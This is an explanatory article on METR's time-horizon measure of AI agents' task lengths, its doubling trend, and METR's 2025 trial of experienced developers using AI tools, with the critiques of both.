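# METR's time-horizon trend and developer trial as evidence about AI timelines

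## What did METR find in 2025, and what was read into it?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit research organisation that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do without human help. In March 2025 it reported that the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July it reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. People now often cite both results in arguments about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a particular capability), usually on opposite sides.

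### METR and its interest in autonomy

METR began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit. It had about 30 people by April 2026, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted. Beth Barnes, its co-founder and chief executive, previously worked on safety research at OpenAI. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether the companies that build AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, look at the results and carry on for many steps without a person stepping in.

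Donations pay for almost all of this work. The first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR promised in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) to spend it on methods for assessing how well advanced AI systems can act as autonomous agents. Other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR says it has accepted no money from AI companies, but it uses a great many free tokens from them (tokens are the units in which the companies meter the use of a model). Barnes has conceded that METR is not immune from conflicting incentives, and gave as one example its openness to donations from individual lab employees, which METR now rules out.

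Interest in agents that write software comes from a worry about feedback. Much of AI research is programming, such as writing training code, setting up experiments and fixing what breaks. If agents could do that work, research would go faster and produce better agents, which would speed it up further. In the full version, called automated AI research, AI systems do the whole job of the people who now build AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which this kind of automation produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

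Every other AI timeline depends on whether and when AI research speeds up. Someone who expects AI to master a skill in 2045, assuming research continues at today's pace, has to move the date earlier if the pace multiplies in 2030. Nobody knows whether it will. When the New York Times asked METR's researchers in spring 2026 how likely a runaway acceleration of this kind was to start within the year, their answers ran from less than 1% to around 10%, a wide spread for colleagues working with the same data.

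Both of the 2025 studies grew out of this question. The link between task length and automated research is plain. The link is less obvious for the trial with programmers, which looks like a study of workplace economics. But Marcus, in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (2025), quotes an email in which METR explained that it wanted to know how close AI was to taking over the job of a research engineer at an AI company. METR said the usual way to find out was to ask the companies' employees how much faster AI made them, but it wanted a measurement instead.

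### March 2025: the time horizon

On 19 March 2025 METR proposed a new measure of AI progress, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% unless another rate is named. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI system runs. A system with a horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

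For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds on these tasks, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

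That number comes from AI agents working alone on test tasks. Nearly all the tasks concern software or AI research, and a program grades the answers. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the tasks, people and tools studied. Here, it means whether the trend also holds for the work that people are paid to do. Kwa and colleagues wrote in their abstract that if the results generalize to real-world software work, then within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that now take a person a month. They also wrote that most of their uncertainty about the date came from external validity and possible changes in the trend, which the error bars on their forecast do not cover.

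### July 2025: the developer trial

METR's other result appeared on 10 July 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial to measure uplift, the gain in a person's output or speed that is due to AI. In a randomized trial, chance decides who or what gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups differ only in the treatment and by luck. This trial randomized tasks rather than developers, and each of the 246 tasks had a roughly even chance of being one on which the developer could use AI tools. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average, and they chose the tasks from work they wanted to do anyway.

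With AI allowed, the tasks took 19% longer. Newspapers usually wrote that the developers were "19% slower". Strictly, 19% more time per task means about 16% less work per hour, but Becker and colleagues also use "slowdown" loosely, and say so. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

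This number applies to experienced people working on their own projects with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing further. They had evidence that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and they thought AI might well save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also did not rule out that later models would speed up these same developers. METR has since tried to test this with a larger experiment, but METR (2026) calls its data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

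### The chart as a forecast

The time-horizon chart spread more widely than anything METR had published before, and METR helped it spread. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, opens with a prediction that within five years agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The conclusion omits the word "software" and predicts that AI systems will carry out "month-long projects" on their own by the end of the decade. A hurried reader could understandably take this to mean projects in general.

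In an August 2025 post about science communication, METR (2025) reported that many readers had understood the paper as a claim about all tasks. METR was comfortable making the claim only about software tasks that a program can score. It had discussed the limits at length in the paper, but wished it had been clearer about them in the blog post that accompanied the paper.

The forecast was persuasive partly because the trend line was so steep. METR pointed out that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the date AI reaches any given horizon would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, which take just under two years at seven months each. But this reasoning holds only if the measurements stay off by the same factor over time. If AI improves more slowly at real projects than at test tasks, the gap between the two widens every year.

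Benjamin Todd provides a good example of the jump from chart to forecast. He argues that AI has not yet automated office work on a large scale because valuable work rarely comes in well-defined, hour-long pieces. People have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep a project going for weeks. Even putting up a shelf involves choosing a design, hiring someone and checking the result. He then says the time-horizon graph suggests that this is about to change. He may be right, but the graph measures only one of the difficulties he lists, the length of the project. METR's test tasks are already defined and involve no colleagues. METR (2026) later gave a similar reason for calling speculation about months-long horizons "fraught", noting that the test tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

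By spring 2026, people were drawing large conclusions from the chart. The New York Times article in The Indian Express describes enthusiasts who thought it showed that machines with most human skills were close, safety campaigners who saw it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The article points out that the chart measures none of these things. Sydney Von Arx, who worked on the horizon study, told MIT Technology Review that there were many ways in which "people are reading too much into the graph", and Thompson used her remark as the starting point for a list of myths about it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further, calling the tasks contrived and the group of people who supplied the human times small and biased. It treats the chart's popularity as a sign of how easily even experts accept flawed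 research when it suits a story they already believe.

Still, the short-timelines reading came from at least one insider as well as from outsiders who had skipped the caveats. Chris Painter, METR's president, knows the caveats as well as anyone, and he told the New York Times that 2026 was the first year in which the automation of AI research felt possible within the year.

### The trial as proof of hype

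The developer trial attracted public attention just as quickly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote about it under the label "breaking news" when it was released in July 2025. He wrote that if the result was general and replicable, it was a serious blow to the flagship use of generative AI. He put the "if" in capitals and quoted METR's caveats, including its view that the result did not reflect a fundamental limit of the models. Fortune retold the experiment as the fable of the tortoise and the hare, with AI as the hare.

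Two months later, The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) used the trial to raise a much broader concern. It opens with the trial, calls it the most rigorous test to date of AI in the real world, and then discusses a stock market and an investment boom that rest on the belief that AI will make workers far more productive. The article's reasoning is that programming is supposed to be what AI does best, so if AI slows down even programmers, the gains that investors are paying for may be a long way off. The longer extract in Inside View (2025) adds that a burst bubble could be far worse than the dot-com crash.

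This argument has some merit, because programming is the field in which AI companies have had the most to show. But METR studied programming in one of the hardest settings for AI, with experts working on code they had known for years. A slowdown there is weak evidence about how AI affects a junior programmer on a new project, and even weaker evidence about the American economy. It is stronger evidence against the narrower belief that a high score on programming tests translates directly into time saved at work. The Atlantic's writer noticed the tension with METR's own March result and asked how both could be true, which most people who cited either result did not do.

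In July 2025, *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, instead took the trial mainly as evidence that users often misjudge their own productivity. It also noted that newer models might give a different result. METR held a similar view.

### What METR thought the trial had shown

In an unusually frank August 2025 post on communication, METR described choosing a title for the trial's main chart. Its researchers expected the chart to circulate without the paper, so the title had to convey much of the finding. Two candidates were "AI Slows Down Developers" and "Developers Overestimate Speedup". METR considered the claim that people are bad at estimating their own speedup a "much more robust" takeaway, for two reasons. First, the statistical evidence for it was stronger. The confidence interval around the slowdown came close to zero at one end, but all of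 it lay far from what the developers had forecast and later believed. Second, a gap between belief and measurement seemed likely to turn up in other settings, but a 19% slowdown did not.

METR still chose the blunter title, which reported the slowdown, because it had measured the effect and trusted the measurement. It also suspected its own judgment. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and that the world was unprepared, and they had just published a trend that fitted this belief. If they were overrating AI, playing down the slowdown would lead others to overrate it too. Their choice of title is some reason to trust them on both studies, though the trial still had only 16 developers.

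METR has since revived the milder framing on its donations page, *Why donate?*. It now sums up the trial by saying that experienced developers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them, and doesn't mention the slowdown. It describes the horizon study as "central to forecasts" of when AI will have transformative effects.

For timelines, the finding about self-estimates may matter more than the 19% slowdown. That figure comes from particular tools in one half-year, and better tools could change it. But forecasters who want to know how much AI already speeds up AI research have often had little evidence except what employees of AI companies say about themselves, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. An engineer at an AI company who reports working twice as fast may be right, but given the trial's results, published in July 2025, the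 report alone is poor evidence of that speedup.

METR's two results can both be true because one concerns an agent's success on self-contained test tasks and the other concerns a programmer's speed with an AI tool. The dispute is over which result is the better guide to the future.

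## How is a time horizon calculated?

METR starts with tasks that take people a known amount of time and records how often an AI model completes each one. It then fits a curve to those results to get the model's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues developed this procedure for their March 2025 paper, and METR has since used it with larger sets of tasks. Most of the judgment calls come early, in choosing the tasks and timing the people who do them, and the calculation that follows is short.

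### The tasks

The original 170 tasks, called TH1, come from three collections. The shortest are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Others are to complete a word of code or decide which team should look into an alert.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because a first attempt to estimate the growth rate without them was inconclusive. That attempt covered nine models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon doubled about every six months over the whole period, but about every three months for the 2024 models alone. The SWAA tasks are very short, so METR could use them to measure much weaker models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, and track the trend over more years. Its staff wrote the tasks before running any model on them, to avoid favouring or handicapping the models.

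HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies another 97 tasks, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one 56-minute task, the person or agent writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The last seven tasks are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. In one, the person or agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) and has to restore as much of its original performance as possible.

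A program scores every task, either as pass or fail or on a scale. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Automatic scoring makes thousands of runs practical, but it narrows the choice of tasks, because a program can check only what somebody has specified in advance. Very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake.

Kwa and colleagues aimed for realistic tasks rather than the ones hardest for current models, which makers of AI tests often seek out. Even so, METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might be able to do in a year or two. This could bias the selection, despite METR's efforts to make each task equally fair to people and models.

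### The human times

METR calls the people it times baseliners. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired outside contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. They used the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

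The length of an HCAST or SWAA task is the geometric mean of the times of people's successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, compared with two and a half for an ordinary mean. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and their times would dominate an ordinary mean. The geometric mean also predicts the models' success better. In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that ordinary means would have made the average times about 25% longer.

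For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours and asked people to get the best score they could. An AI agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours.

Counting only successes is a more debatable choice. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. If half the people who try a task give up and the others finish in two hours, two hours probably understates its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues accept this and expect it to make their time estimates for the longest tasks too short, which would make AI models look weaker than they are. They left out the failures because many had little to do with the task. Some contractors lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to something easier.

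When METR applies its method to the baseliners themselves, those failures bring their 50% horizon down to about an hour and a half, even though METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that led it to discard the failures. If the figure were accurate, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would already have overtaken skilled professionals.

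METR had no valid human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them from test runs that had not followed the timing rules and from the lengths of similar tasks. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview, Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, recalls a task that he thinks was estimated this way. It requires finding two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The task's length is hard to guess because someone who knows the published attacks has a large head start.

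Estimates of this kind matter disproportionately because most of the longer tasks depend on them. A colleague of the January note's author pointed out that if METR consistently guesses too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The measured times are also noisy. METR (2026) calculated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

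Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, asked Rein whether time measures difficulty at all. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how, yet it seems much harder. Rein agreed that the measure leaves out this kind of difficulty and said the omission was deliberate. AI models already answer olympiad questions that nearly everyone would get wrong, but they have often failed at chores such as booking a flight. So METR wanted to set specialist knowledge aside and capture something closer to the number of steps a task requires. Rein called this an open area and made only cautious claims about the measure.

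### The AI runs

An AI model needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to attempt tasks like these. METR's basic scaffold lets the model issue a command, shows it the result, and repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs at each task, without task-specific hints. GPT-2 could not work with the scaffold, so they gave it zero on all the longer tasks. That assumption seems safe, since the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them.

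The average success rates show why METR needed all three collections:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | no figure | 65% | 40% |

SWAA separates GPT-2 from GPT-3 but is useless for comparing recent models, which get almost everything right. RE-Bench barely registers anything before o3.

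Success also falls steadily as tasks get longer. The logarithm of the human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in average success rates, which is the best evidence that METR's scale reflects how difficult tasks are for AI. This relationship may not hold for every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success. Price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, and METR's January note acknowledges that the reason for the missing correlation is unclear.

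### From success rates to a horizon

For each model METR fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, that links the length of a task to the chance of success:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the task's length in minutes. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1−p). The values of α and β differ from model to model. A larger α raises the chance of success at every length, and β determines how steeply that chance falls each time the length doubles.

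At the 50% horizon, the odds of success are one to one, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So α = β·log₂(t), which gives t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a horizon of 64 minutes and β = 0.7. Since log₂(64) = 6, α must be 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. For an eight-minute task, log₂(8) = 3, so the right-hand side is 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1, which means odds of about eight to one, or a success rate of 89%. For a 512-minute task, log₂(512) = 9, so the right-hand side is −2.1 and the success rate is 11%. The model therefore fails on some tasks much shorter than its horizon and succeeds on some that are much longer. With this slope, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, such as the 80% horizon, which is about 16 minutes here.

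METR chooses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. HCAST, for instance, includes a family of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make several. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR adapted the method from the statistics of human exams, where the same type of curve relates a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. Examiners usually have to infer each question's difficulty from the candidates' answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so it can express each model's horizon in minutes and calculate it without data from other models.

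To calculate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples its data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks, then runs, and recalculates the horizon each time. The margins are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was entirely unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

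### From horizons to a doubling time

METR next plots the logarithm of each horizon against the date the company announced the model, and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on this plot means the horizon multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the line rises by b doublings a year, the doubling time is 1/b years.

The version of the paper that METR released in March 2025 used 13 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18, its updated version 29, o1 39, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues' revision for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses 12 such models, including o3, and gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. In both versions,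 the horizon doubles about every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year.

The trend is much more certain than the points on it because the errors are largely shared. If METR happens to have chosen tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long and the whole line moves up, but its slope hardly changes. The horizons also range so widely, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes (a factor of about 3,300), that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. In its January note, METR therefore stands by the long-run slope and treats the horizon of any particular model as much less important. METR switched to a larger suite of tasks that month and again found a long-run doubling time of about seven months (METR, 2026).

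### What the newer models did better

Kwa and colleagues also read records of the runs to see what had changed. They attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and more competent tool use.

METR sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 by cause. Repeating an action that was not working accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and two of o1's. In one run, a GPT-4 model put a stray backslash into a program and could not remove it. On the same kind of task, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet botched several edits, then rewrote the file from scratch. Newer models also used tools better. GPT-3 often got the format of a command wrong, and GPT-4o sometimes used a separate command to write each line of a script, whereas o1-preview edited files without trouble.

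o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The sample is small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable. The newer models still had trouble when the task gave no feedback on whether their answer was right, and they tended to guess how an unfamiliar program worked before opening its manual. These weaknesses are part of what METR later called messiness, and they affect how well the horizon applies to ordinary work.

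### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long they take the agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. An agent also can't lengthen its horizon by completing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

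The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Even within METR's tasks, the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

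A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR's baseliners knew the field but had never seen the project, so METR suggests thinking of them as new employees or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. A model with a one-hour horizon may therefore fail at tasks that an expert could finish in ten minutes on familiar code.

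A two-hour horizon does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors are damaging or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated. An agent may need help half as often but run into more complicated problems, which take people longer to fix. According to METR's January note, researchers who want to convert a horizon into a gain in speed would have to measure how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the rest themselves. The horizon calculation includes none of that time.

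## How solid is the doubling trend?

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen by about half since March 2025. Newer models account for part of the fall, and the rest comes from leaving out the early years and changing the tasks.

| Date | Estimate or change | Result | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1, models from 2019 to 2025 | Doubling in about seven months | 3.3-fold |
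| January 2026 | TH1.1, models since 2023 | Doubling in 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, models since 2024 | Doubling in 89 days | 17-fold |
| March 2026 | Correction to the curve fitting | Recent horizons up to 20% shorter | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview on TH1.1 | Horizon of at least 16 hours | |
| November 2026 | TH2 | Doubling in a reported 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice among these figures matters, as the growth column shows. If a model has a one-hour horizon today, its successor next year would have a horizon of a little over three hours at the first rate and about 17 hours at the third.

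### From seven months to less than four

METR's TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. The time horizon of models released since 2024 doubled every 109 days on TH1 and every 89 days on TH1.1, so changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling time by almost a fifth. METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It also did not re-run pre-2023 models on TH1.1, so the long-run doubling time of about seven months that it reported again in January is only partly a new measurement.

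The March correction fixed a mistake in how METR applied regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following sparse data too closely. The fix shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day rate. That is a noticeable change to one model's score but has little effect on a trend that covers several years. More worryingly, METR observed that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of this kind as models solved more of the suite.

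METR published results from a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title is that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two TH1.1 figures for recent models. The difference from 89 days is not evidence of a slowdown, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

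### What the longest tasks rest on

TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The word "estimated" matters because METR was already short of measured times for long tasks before it added longer ones.

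TH1.1 contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite of 228 tasks, only 29% rely on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Money is one reason for the shortage. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Three successful attempts would cost at least $24,000. METR would also have to pay for failed attempts, and about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the first suite failed. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on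 a test.

Errors in the estimates have little effect on the doubling time if they are off by the same factor for every task. But the estimates are concentrated at one end of the scale, so errors in them could distort the trend. In Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months. If the experts had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, so that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really six hours, the doubling time would be 4.4 months. If they had underestimated those tasks by the same factor, it would be 2.7 months.

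Nobody outside METR can tell from such a calculation whether the estimates are wrong, or in which direction. But the same error would affect the trend since 2019 far less, because that trend covers many more doublings.

### Why the upper bound disappears

An ordinary AI test stops being useful when the best models near the maximum score, because their scores bunch together. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, which leaves little room for improvement. When models reach the top of METR's suite, their estimated horizons spread out instead.

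To find a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and longer tasks that it usually fails. The passes rule out a short horizon, but if the model solves nearly every task, few failures remain to rule out a long one. A curve of success rate against task length that crosses 50% at 20 hours may then fit the results about as well as one that crosses at 60 hours, and the suite has no tasks that long.

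Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this point. Its estimated horizon is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed a horizon of 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. The difference between 14 and a half hours and the 12-hour estimate is about the size of the March correction.

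Opus 4.6 also had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1, which has more of these tasks. But the longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, and within months models were too capable for the suite to measure precisely. In May 2026, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and called any measurement above that length unreliable on the suite.

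That bound is easy to mistake for a point on the trend line. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. Completing some such tasks is a weaker achievement than a 16-hour horizon, and METR's result did not establish how far beyond 16 hours the model's horizon extended.

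### Is each doubling the same size?

METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's data, which cover 26 models and 228 tasks.

They assumed only that difficulty never falls as human time rises, and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. In their fuller model, each task also has its own difficulty, which they inferred from which AI models pass and fail it. A ten-minute task that nearly every AI model fails counts as harder than one that nearly every AI model solves. They then compared the tasks' difficulty with the time people need.

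The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

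Nguyen and Fithian tested for overfitting by fitting their statistical models to about four fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the results on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AI models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, though, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, and for the strongest ones the old and new curves nearly coincide.

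This result matters more for interpreting METR's figures for 2023 and 2024 than those for 2026. The figures rise from four minutes for GPT-4 to 29 minutes for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all of that rise lies on the flat stretch. The models did improve, but by less than a sevenfold increase suggests.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results partly supports METR's chart. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting anything into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability well but have an unreliable scale of hours.

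An unreliable scale becomes a bigger problem with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and task length should continue beyond the present range. If difficulty levels off again between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a modest improvement could raise a model's time horizon from the lower figure to the higher, and the chart would show a leap. If difficulty rises steeply instead, real progress could look like a stall. Either could happen with a suite such as TH2, and METR would have to plot difficulty against time for the new tasks to find out.

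### The objection to hours as a scale

Other critics reject the scale more broadly. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that the time a task takes people is not the same as its difficulty. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis extends the objection to every general measure of AI. He imagines someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These steps are equal on the scale that logistic curves use, because the logarithm of the odds goes from 0 to 1 to 2, but that doesn't show that the person's mathematical ability rose by equal amounts.

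Lewis is right about this, and METR cannot fix it by collecting more data. But a scale can be useful without equal steps. Kwa and colleagues found that human time predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks, and so did Nguyen and Fithian. A longer horizon on these tasks therefore indicates a more capable model, even if nobody can say how much more capable.

Lewis's other argument is harder to answer because it concerns growth. Defenders of the trend often cite other measures that agree with it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, also shows faster progress from 2024. Lewis replies that the agreement may come from a shared measurement flaw. Test makers choose tasks with current models in mind, and AI companies consider the tests when developing models, so two indices can show faster progress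 at the same time without independently confirming each other.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Transformer article against METR's graph, makes a similar case in a reply to his critics there. He says many of the human times behind other benchmarks' horizons are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and that AI companies are "aggressively fine-tuning" their models for all of these tests. If he is right, a second benchmark adds some evidence for the trend, but much less than an independent measurement would.

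### The people METR timed

Witkin's main criticism concerns the baseliners, whom METR found primarily through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. 140 people made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, and Transformer calculates that the horizon study had roughly three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from three acquaintances of METR's staff to programmers as a whole.

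Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. That incentive existed, but bonuses made it weaker than he suggests. Each successful baseliner received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose the rate is $75 and the average time is four hours. Someone who finishes first, after three hours, earns $225 in wages and $450 in bonuses, or $675. Someone who takes five hours over the same work and isn't the fastest earns $525. Working slowly earns more only for people who don't expect to finish first, and even they might earn more by starting another task.

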